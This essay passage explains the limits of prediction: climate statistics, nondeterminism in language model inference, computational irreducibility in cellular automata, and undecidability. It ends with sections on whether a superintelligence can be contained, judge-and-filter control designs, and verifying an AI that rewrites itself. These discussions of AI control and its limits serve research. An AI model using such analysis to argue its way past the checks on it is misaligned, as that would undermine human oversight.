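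Lorenz defined climate in the same way, as the statistics of the atmosphere's states over a long but finite period. He distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about how these statistics will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. The second is about how they would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide, and does not require knowing the weather on any date.

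Predictions of the first kind can succeed because parts of the system change slowly. If a warm patch of ocean lasts for months and makes some weather patterns more common, a forecaster can predict how much more common they will be for as long as the patch lasts. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) describe forecasts two to six weeks ahead as a "predictability desert" in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, because the starting state of the air has lost most of its predictive value by then and the slow components help only modestly. Forecasts at this range give probabilities, such as the chance that a week's temperature will fall in the top fifth of its usual range.

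Averaging does not guarantee a prediction, however. Lorenz pointed out that a system may have two or more possible climates, each of which would last forever once established. The starting state determines which one occurs, so a small error in that state could make even the predicted long-run statistics wrong. Climate models must also respond correctly to conditions that nobody has observed, and better measurement of today's weather would not fix errors in that response. Beucler and colleagues report that some machine-learned models reproduce many features of the recent climate but underestimate past warming, and that the models' results differ from one another when researchers raise sea temperatures uniformly.

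### Language models without random sampling

A computer program's starting state can be copied exactly, unlike the state of the atmosphere, which nobody can measure completely. Yet a language model often gives different answers to the same question, even with random sampling switched off.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the program normally picks one at random, weighted by those scores. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

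The variation comes from rounding. Computers store most such numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Computing a token's score takes very many additions.

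*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order varies. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that run the language model divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Batches are larger when the server is busy, so the number of other people sending requests can change the last digits of a user's scores. Many people had blamed parallel processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but the routines normally used avoid this problem and give identical results for identical inputs. The server as a whole is therefore deterministic, and a user sees variation because the results also depend on other people's requests, which the user does not know.

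A change in the last digits usually has no visible effect, because the same token still has the highest score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19 per cent. All 62 were among the 4 per cent of cases in which the top two scores were nearly tied. The top token never changed when the model processed the texts alone a second time, or when the comparison used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

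A rare change matters because the model reads its own text before choosing each new token. Once one token differs, every later choice starts from a different text, and the two versions may never match again. If tokens are treated as independent and each has a 0.19 per cent chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in a 300-token answer is more than 40 per cent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 54 per cent of a model's answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. The error in the doubling example grows smoothly, but here a difference in the last digit has no visible effect until it tips a near-tie and changes the word in a single step.

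Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

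The researchers then replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines. Meteorologists cannot remove their errors in a similar way, because those errors come from what they cannot observe.

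Reproducing a text on another machine also requires matching the number format. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, and between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different outputs. Complete knowledge of a language-model agent therefore includes its arithmetic and the load on its server, as well as its parameters and prompt. In a group of such agents, one changed word can also appear in messages that the others read.

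Even so, much about the Feynman answers was predictable without these details. All 1,000 gave the same date and city of birth, and at the 103rd token they differed only in how they named the place. A forecaster who had seen a few hundred runs under similar load could also have predicted that about 1 per cent of the next thousand would use the rarer wording, though not which ones. Small errors make the exact text unpredictable, like the exact weather next month, but frequencies and shared content remain predictable as long as they do not themselves depend on a near-tie.

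## When there is no faster way than running the system

A forecaster who has an exact copy of a program and its starting state avoids the measurement errors that limit weather forecasts. The forecast may still come too late, because working out what the program will do takes time, and how much time depends on whether the process has a shortcut.

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) describes a process whose outcome can be calculated much faster than by simulating every step. A bacterium divides into two, each of those divides, and so on, and none of them dies. Counting the bacteria after *n* generations by adding one for every division takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Doubling the total once per generation takes *n* doublings, and calculating 2ⁿ by repeated squaring takes roughly log *n* multiplications. For 1,024 generations, these methods take about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ additions, 1,024 doublings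 and ten squarings, respectively.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it. In a 2002 passage that Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes, Wolfram wrote that predicting such a system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

### Wolfram's cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together by the same local rule, like Conway's Game of Life. Wolfram worked mainly with a simpler kind, a single row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. These three values form one of eight neighbourhoods, from 000 to 111. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each neighbourhood, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named by the binary number its eight results form when read in order from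 111 to 000.

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by behaviour. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, and class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. In class 4, small structures move across a regular background and collide in complicated ways. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

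Random-looking behaviour is poor evidence that running a system is the fastest way to predict it. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives rule 90 as an example of class 3, whose patterns look random, although from a single 1 it produces a nested pattern, which would put it in class 2. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. It follows that after 1,024 steps a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was 1 at the start, and the same holds for any other power of two. To predict that cell, a forecaster can read two starting values instead of making just over a million cell updates.

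The case for rule 110 is much stronger. Matthew Cook showed that it is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Finding that row is extremely hard, but possible in principle. A method that drastically shortened every run of rule 110 would therefore drastically shorten every computation. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out, because it shows that for any reasonable limit on the number of steps, some tasks can be done within the limit but not in far fewer steps. Some runs of rule 110 are still easy to predict. If every cell starts at 0, for example, nothing ever changes.

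Nobody has such an argument for most other rules, including rule 30, Wolfram's favourite. Its centre column is the sequence of values that one cell takes when it starts as 1 and every other cell starts as 0. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) noted that the column doesn't become periodic in the first billion steps and asked for a proof that it never does. He also asked whether computing the *n*th value takes at least on the order of *n* steps, a question listed with a $10,000 prize in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest*. Even a proof that it does would leave room for a large shortcut, because finding that value by running the rule takes on the order of *n*² cell updates.

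### Coarse rules that skip the details

Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes in nature make complex systems so hard to model. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that this assumes the forecaster wants every detail. They divided a cellular automaton's row of cells into blocks of equal length, gave each block a single coarse value, and looked for a rule that could update these values without using the individual cells.

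Their condition is strict. Running the original rule and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse rule. Let *A* be the original rule, *B* the coarse rule, *C* the coarse-graining, and *T* the number of original steps in one coarse step. Then for every starting row *x* and every number *t* of coarse steps,

*C*(*A*ᵀᵗ(*x*)) = *B*ᵗ(*C*(*x*)),

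where *A*ᵀᵗ means *T* × *t* steps of rule *A*. A coarse rule that meets this condition gives exact forecasts of the coarse values. The record of "same" and "different" for the three-agent ring fails it, because "different" could lead to either.

Rule 146, a class 3 rule, has a coarse rule of this kind. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. One step of the coarse rule covers three steps of rule 146.

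The coarse rule follows from the table. If three cells in a row are all 1 after a step, each must have had the neighbourhood 111, 100 or 001 before it, and adjacent neighbourhoods share two cells. If the left cell had 100, the middle cell's neighbourhood began with 00 and must have been 001. The right cell's then began with 01, but rule 146 turns both 010 and 011 into 0. If the left cell had 001, the middle cell's neighbourhood began with 01, which is impossible for the same reason. So all three had 111, which means that three 1s in a row can only come from five. Likewise, those five can only come from seven, and the seven from nine. A block is therefore 1 after a coarse step exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 1 before, which is rule 128.

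Rule 128 is easy to predict, because every run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. If a row under rule 146 contains 33 full blocks side by side, with 0s beyond them, no full block will be left after 17 coarse steps (51 ordinary steps), and none can form again.

This forecast leaves out almost everything that makes rule 146 look complicated. In a random row of a million cells, the longest run of 1s is usually about 20 cells long. After about ten steps, every block counts as 0 permanently, while the cells keep changing in a seemingly random way. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld also changed a starting row slightly without altering any coarse value. The difference spread through the row without limit, but the coarse forecast stayed correct.

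They contrast this with a coarse-graining of the same rule that uses blocks of six cells and merges only blocks whose differences die out within a few steps. It has 62 coarse values in place of the original 64 kinds of block, so it loses very little information, but its behaviour is as complicated as before. To get a simple rule, they had to discard details that affect the future of individual cells.

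Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically and found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 rules. Not all 240 are predictable, because some of their coarse rules are as complicated as the originals. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They suspect they failed on these only because they lacked computing power. The search grows quickly with block size, since there are 65,534 non-trivial ways to reduce blocks of four cells to a 0 or a 1, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

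### Whether the coarse variables are the ones that matter

Rule 110 also has a predictable coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted a block of five cells as 1 if it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row, and every block is 0 after one coarse step. This forecast is correct for every starting row and for all time, but it only rules out one pattern, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

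Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more informative case in a universal automaton with 14 cell values, designed by Albert and Culik. Its coarse version has four values, never changes, and records the positions of three kinds of permanent structure. However, Albert and Culik had left part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their values, which may have made permanent structures more likely.

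Rule 110 also allows limited savings in computation without loss of detail. Many blocks of 21 cells can no longer occur after the first 21 steps, so a table that moves whole blocks forward 21 steps at a time can leave out about 97 per cent of its entries. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility". They reduce the computation needed for each stretch of the run, but a longer forecast still takes more work.

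Sometimes a forecaster wants only the coarse variables. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a 1 is a car, and a car moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and obtained a coarse rule with three values, which correspond roughly to empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. The number of cars is an even coarser variable, but it can still be useful. If cars fill more than half the cells on a ring road, at least two are always adjacent, and the one behind cannot move. A traffic planner can therefore predict that at least one car will always be waiting, without knowing where any of the cars are.

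A system is not guaranteed to have coarse variables that are both predictable and relevant. Sornette (2025) therefore goes too far in *Mastering Uncertainty* by concluding from Israeli and Goldenfeld's work that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld give evidence that nearly every cellular automaton has some valid coarse rule at a large enough scale, but many of these rules are trivial in the same way as the one for rule 110. They describe the choice of variables as only partly ours, since the system limits which coarse descriptions are possible.

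A large-scale event can also depend on a long computation. Suppose a group of trading programs will sell everything, and crash the market, if a calculation that takes a billion steps and has no shortcut ends in an even number. Even a forecaster who only wants to know whether the market will crash has to run the whole calculation.

### Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram never made clear what counts as a step of computation and gave no formal proof. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several possible meanings of irreducibility and argues that each rules out only prediction to the highest standard.

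On one reading, an irreducible system is subject to the halting problem. No single method can then determine for every starting row whether the system will halt, but different methods may each work for a broad range of rows.

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed calling a process irreducible only if, as the forecast gets longer, no other method's work grows more slowly than the work of running the process. A method whose work grows more slowly is guaranteed to be faster only when the forecast is long enough. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, a wasteful version of the doubling method takes longer than counting every division until about the tenth generation, although its work grows far more slowly.

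Other authors call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast exact method is known. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns. That estimate assumes the computer tries every possible order. Quick methods find routes that are nearly as short, and specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of towns.

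Real predictions are never perfect, but some are better than others. Meteorologists often grade them with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who are both right on 60 per cent of days. One is always 60 per cent sure and scores 0.48, and the other is always 90 per cent sure and scores 0.66. The definition of irreducibility does not imply that a forecaster must score badly.

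This creates a dilemma for philosophers such as Bedau and Philippe Huneman, who use irreducibility to explain why emergent behaviour is unpredictable. If they require a perfect forecast, every natural process counts as emergent, because nobody can predict any physical system perfectly. If they accept a good forecast, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates Bedau's view with a pinball machine, where no formula seems to give the ball's position, but replies that someone might still predict it very accurately. Tabatabaei Ghomi also argues that treating emergence as a matter of degree does not solve the problem, because the amount of computation a forecast takes depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step.

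The dilemma is serious for pinball but less so for software. Perfect prediction is an ordinary standard for a digital system that someone can copy exactly, and only some of these systems can be predicted perfectly without running every step. Rule 90 has an exact shortcut for every starting row, while rule 110 provably has no comparable one. Irreducibility therefore separates some digital systems from others when the standard is perfect prediction. Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that it doesn't rule out a good approximate forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

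### Limits that rest on unproved assumptions

The time hierarchy theorem is proven, but many other claims that a forecast is hard depend on a conjecture. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a network of two-valued agents has a resting state, meaning a joint state that no agent would change. The forecaster can write down conditions that link each agent's value to the values it reads, then check whether any joint state meets them all. If no agent reads more than two others, this is a case of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of up to three yes-or-no variables to have a stated value. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes up to 2ⁿ trials.

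In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. More exactly, for some constant ε > 0, no method solves every case in about 2^(ε*n*) steps. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, although Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted it publicly.

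AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow wrote about it that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The exponent still grows almost as fast as *n*, but its ratio to *n* shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

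Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis have therefore lost that support. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and also unproved assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. An example is the problem of colouring the *n* points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out every method whose exponent becomes negligible compared with *n*. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent of *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1, but allows one such as *n*/log *n*.

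The new methods are of no practical use to forecasters. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a general 3-SAT problem would need about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. In a simplified model of the computation required, no method of the same type can help below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

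Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the result to machines that may have several permitted next steps at each moment. For such a machine, the question is whether any sequence of permitted steps leads to a given outcome within *t* steps. Whether any series of choices by a group of agents could end in disaster is a question of this form. Checking every sequence takes time exponential in *t*, and Strassle proved that a method with a slightly smaller exponent always exists.

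All these results concern how the work increases as problems grow without limit. Even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been true, a particular network of 300 agents might have been easy to predict, and programs routinely solve regular 3-SAT problems with many thousands of variables. A network that was hard to predict before October 2026 is just as hard now.

### When a simulation is a prediction

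Irreducibility limits how few steps a forecaster can take, but not how fast each step can be computed. A simulation can therefore predict an irreducible process, as in the computer run of the R pentomino, if it starts from the right state and finishes before the event.

An exact simulation of AI agents may be no faster than the agents themselves, because it has to perform the same calculations. Suppose a group of agents exchanges 1,000 messages one after another, and each message takes ten seconds to compute. The exchange lasts nearly three hours, and a forecaster with the same equipment needs as long to simulate it. The forecaster can still finish first if the agents spend much of their time waiting for people or other programs, or if the forecaster runs a copy the day before the agents start work.

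Starting a simulation early works only if the forecaster already knows the starting state and every input that will arrive later. A simulation that uses yesterday's prices may poorly predict how the agents will respond to today's. If a process is both irreducible and sensitive to small errors, the forecaster has to simulate every step while the error grows. Running many simulations from slightly different starting states, as weather forecasters do, can still give the probability of each outcome, but it requires much more computation.

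A simulation also covers only the steps it runs. A group of agents that has not reached a certain state after a million simulated steps may still reach it on the next one.

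## Questions about behaviour that no general method can answer

A simulation cannot by itself show that an event will never happen, however long it runs. Showing that requires an argument that covers all future steps. Computer scientists call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly, and they have proved that some classes are undecidable. A faster computer can simulate an irreducible process sooner, but it cannot make an undecidable class decidable.

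### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will ever halt, or finish, on a given input. The result goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work, and Strachey (1965) gave a short proof in a letter to a journal, *An impossible program*. He assumed that a perfect checker exists and then built a program that the checker gets wrong.

1. Suppose a checker takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
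2. Write a second program, Contrary, whose input is the text of a program. Contrary uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker outputs "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker outputs "halts", Contrary runs forever. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts. The checker is wrong either way, which contradicts the first step.

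Everything in Contrary apart from the checker is easy to program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Each checker has its own Contrary, a program built to do the opposite of what that checker predicts, but people may find this program easy to predict. If a real checker outputs "runs forever" for its Contrary, we can see that the program halts, and somebody could write a second checker that gets it right. The second checker would then fail on its own Contrary.

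### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute, meaning the output a program gives for each input and the inputs on which it never finishes. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists several questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, including whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, and whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs.

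The proof shows that a general method for answering any such question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether program *P* halts on input *x*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares every number it receives if *P* halts on *x*, and never outputs anything if *P* runs forever. Applying the tool to the new program would therefore show whether *P* halts on *x*, without running either program.

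The theorem does not cover a program's length, which anyone can measure by counting characters. It also does not cover the running time on a given input, because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds. One can check whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. However, some questions outside the theorem are undecidable for other reasons. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its running time grows no faster than the square of the input's length.

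Setting a deadline can make an undecidable question about behaviour decidable. No general method can determine, for every group of trading programs with unlimited memory, whether the group will ever sell everything. A forecaster who knows the starting state and the inputs can determine whether a group will do so within the next billion steps, though the answer may come too late.

### Reducing harm to halting

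Alfonseca and colleagues applied these ideas to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They asked whether an algorithm could decide, for every program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.

One proof that no algorithm can always predict harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which receives a description of a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. HaltHarm runs *T* on *I*, then carries out an operation that harms people. Running *T* harms nobody, because *T* has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so an algorithm that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

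The application to superintelligence depends on strong assumptions. The machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine, which requires unlimited memory, and to receive any input that a Turing machine could. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by treating both the program and the state of the world as arbitrarily complex. They also assume the machine has at least one harmful operation that takes a finite time.

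The proof does not rely on any facts about intelligence or harm. If HaltHarm printed the letter A instead of harming people, the same steps would show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print an A. Programmers still often know what their programs will print.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence. They define containment as stopping every harmful run and allowing every other run. Their proof does not rule out a controller that stops every harmful run and some harmless ones too. A controller that stops everything would meet this weaker standard but make the machine useless, so the practical question is how many harmless runs a safe controller has to stop.

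### From all programs to one system

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour, and infers that powerful enough AI models will be unpredictable. This inference fails because undecidability applies to an infinite class of cases. A yes-or-no question about one program with one input is answered correctly either by an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or by one that always outputs "no". The forecaster may not know which algorithm is correct, but a proof could settle that.

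The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a similar objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that a particular operating system meets its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a puzzle that shows how an undecidable class can contain solvable cases. Among all Turing machines with a given number of internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, a busy beaver leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm identifies the busy beavers of every size. For any one size there are finitely many machines, so a finite table of correct answers exists, although someone still has to find it. There are about 17 trillion machines with five internal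 states, and about 40 were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the rest with a computer-checked proof. The five-state busy beaver is a machine that two researchers had found in 1989, and it halts after 47,176,870 steps.

Some individual cases may still be impossible to prove. Suppose a computer could list a set of true axioms that proved, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. The computer could then settle any halting question by running the program while searching through all proofs from those axioms, because it would eventually either see the program halt or find a proof that it never will. Since the halting problem is undecidable, for any set of true axioms that a computer can list, there is a program that runs forever but that the axioms cannot prove does so. Stronger axioms may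 prove it for that program, but they will fail to prove it for others.

Alfonseca and colleagues also have a better argument than the one about arbitrary programs. Even a single program can raise an undecidable class of questions if it will run any program it receives as input, and they assume that a superintelligence is such a program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that a useful AI would mostly choose programs that are likely to finish. The second reply is weaker, because an AI agent that runs code for its users does not choose all the code itself, and a user might supply a program that nobody can analyse. However, if the agent stops every program after an hour, it no longer matters whether that program would ever have halted.

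### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Turing's proof applies only to a checker that must always output "halts" or "runs forever". A checker that can also output "unknown" can be correct whenever it gives a definite answer. It must output "unknown" for some programs, and it is useful only if it rarely does so on programs that people care about.

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked language models to predict whether each of 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition would halt on every possible input. A correct "halts" earned two points, and a correct "runs forever" earned one point if it came with a valid proof. "Unknown" earned nothing. A wrong "runs forever" lost 16 points, and a wrong "halts" lost 32 because a program that unexpectedly never stops can bring down a system.

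The researchers took ten answers from a model for each program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all its definite answers agreed. Under this rule, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only one specialised tool in the competition did better. GPT-5's answers were unanimous for 97 per cent of the programs. The rule helped weaker models much more, and raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 225 to 2,895.

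Unanimous answers can still be wrong, so using a language model in this way does not guarantee that its definite answers are correct. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, its proof passed an automatic check only 41 per cent of the time. The models also did worse on longer programs, and Sultan and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in programs that run several processes at once, which most resemble a multi-agent system.

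### Finite systems that are too large to check

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem for any one of them is decidable in principle. An observer can run a deterministic machine with no further inputs until it halts or repeats a state, and if it repeats a state it will never halt.

The number of states makes this reply much weaker in practice. Twenty agents with ten states each have 10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion joint states per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A million such computers could finish in little more than a day, but 40 agents have 10⁴⁰ joint states, and the same computers would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

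A forecaster who knows the starting state may not need to check most of these states, because a single trajectory can begin to repeat after a few steps. The total number matters when the forecaster wants to know whether any starting state leads to disaster, or when outside inputs could push the system from one trajectory to another. This total is far larger for language-model agents, because their state includes the text they have read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single agent could have read any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

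Checking states one by one is the crudest method, and a proof can make it unnecessary. The proof that the ring of three agents never settles also works for a ring of 1,001 agents, which has about 2 × 10³⁰¹ joint states. Such proofs often depend on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no permitted step can break. But there is no guarantee of finding a short proof for a system that was built without one in mind.

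### Building only systems with a proof

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building systems from a finite set of components that are known to have the desired property, and combining them only through operations that preserve it. There are infinitely many such combinations, and each can be proved to have the property.

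Halting is their simplest example. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always halts, and it still does if another layer is added. For other properties, they assume that someone has written a judge, a program that approves or rejects an output given its input. If every input is *L* bits long, one could in principle test the network on all 2ᴸ inputs. For inputs of 100 characters, at eight bits each, that is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ tests.

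Melo and colleagues therefore recommend a filter. A judge examines each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge is known to approve. Every output the system releases then has the judge's approval, even if nobody understands the network. Writing a judge that captures what people want is still the main difficulty, as they acknowledge.

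The design also makes the system somewhat less capable. Running the judge takes time, and the replacement outputs may be useless. An AI agent that calls a language model repeatedly might never stop, so a counter has to stop it, which leaves tasks that need more steps unfinished. A designer who accepts only systems with a proof must also reject safe systems that nobody can prove safe. Melo and colleagues report no experiments, so they don't estimate how large these losses would be.

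They also suggest reducing the agent's score by an amount that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Stopping would then be the better choice, but the agent is guaranteed to stop only if it maximises its score. A counter that cuts off the agent does not depend on its goals.

The paper's title overstates what guaranteed halting achieves. A program can take a number *n*, run another program *P* for *n* steps, and output "harm" if *P* has halted by then and "safe" otherwise. This program always halts, but whether it ever outputs "harm" depends on whether *P* ever halts, which no general method can decide. Guaranteed halting therefore does not make other properties decidable when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The exhaustive test works because the inputs have a fixed length, and the filter works because it judges only one output at a time.

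Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that limiting the question to finite, halting machines only replaces one difficulty with others. Checking one finite system may take an impossibly long time. Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, published in 1950, also establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every condition written in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite systems. A designer could reply that a product only has to meet one condition in one system. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI able to rewrite its own program might become a system that nobody has checked, and proves that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite.

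This is a serious problem for an AI that may rewrite itself in any way. But Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only once a system has stopped changing what it computes, which does not follow. Suppose a program always outputs 2, then rewrites itself to always output 4, then 6, and so on. It never stops changing what it computes, but a one-line proof shows that its output will always be even. An AI could similarly accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, though it would then have to reject improvements that it cannot prove safe.

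### Parts and wholes

A guarantee about each agent may not hold for the group. Two agents that always finish each reply can still keep replying to each other forever. If a filter limits each of 1,000 trading agents to selling 100 shares a minute, the group can still sell 100,000 shares a minute.

*Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* (Bulin, 2025) claims that undecidability spreads through a system, both from the whole to its parts and from the parts to the whole. If that were true, a single agent with undecidable behaviour might make the whole group's behaviour undecidable.

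The theorem in the paper covers only inferences from the whole system to a part. Let *f*_A(*x*) be the output of the whole system for input *x*, and *f*_B(*x*) the output of one part. Suppose that *f*_A(*x*) = *z*(*f*_B(*x*), *ψ*(*x*)), where *ψ* stands for everything else in the system and *z* combines the two, and that algorithms can compute *z* and *ψ* for every input. If an algorithm could also compute *f*_B, we could compute *f*_A by running all three. So if no algorithm can compute *f*_A, none can compute *f*_B.

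This is correct, but it is only the familiar fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function. The difficulty lies in part B because the other parts are assumed to have none, so it does not follow that every part of an undecidable system is undecidable.

Bulin offers no proof that undecidable behaviour in one part makes the behaviour of the whole undecidable, and this is false in general. Suppose one agent runs arbitrary programs, and a supervisor shuts the whole group down after an hour. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the agent would eventually finish if left running, but the group always stops within the hour. The undecidable part may also have no effect on the outcome of interest, even if the rest of the system uses it.

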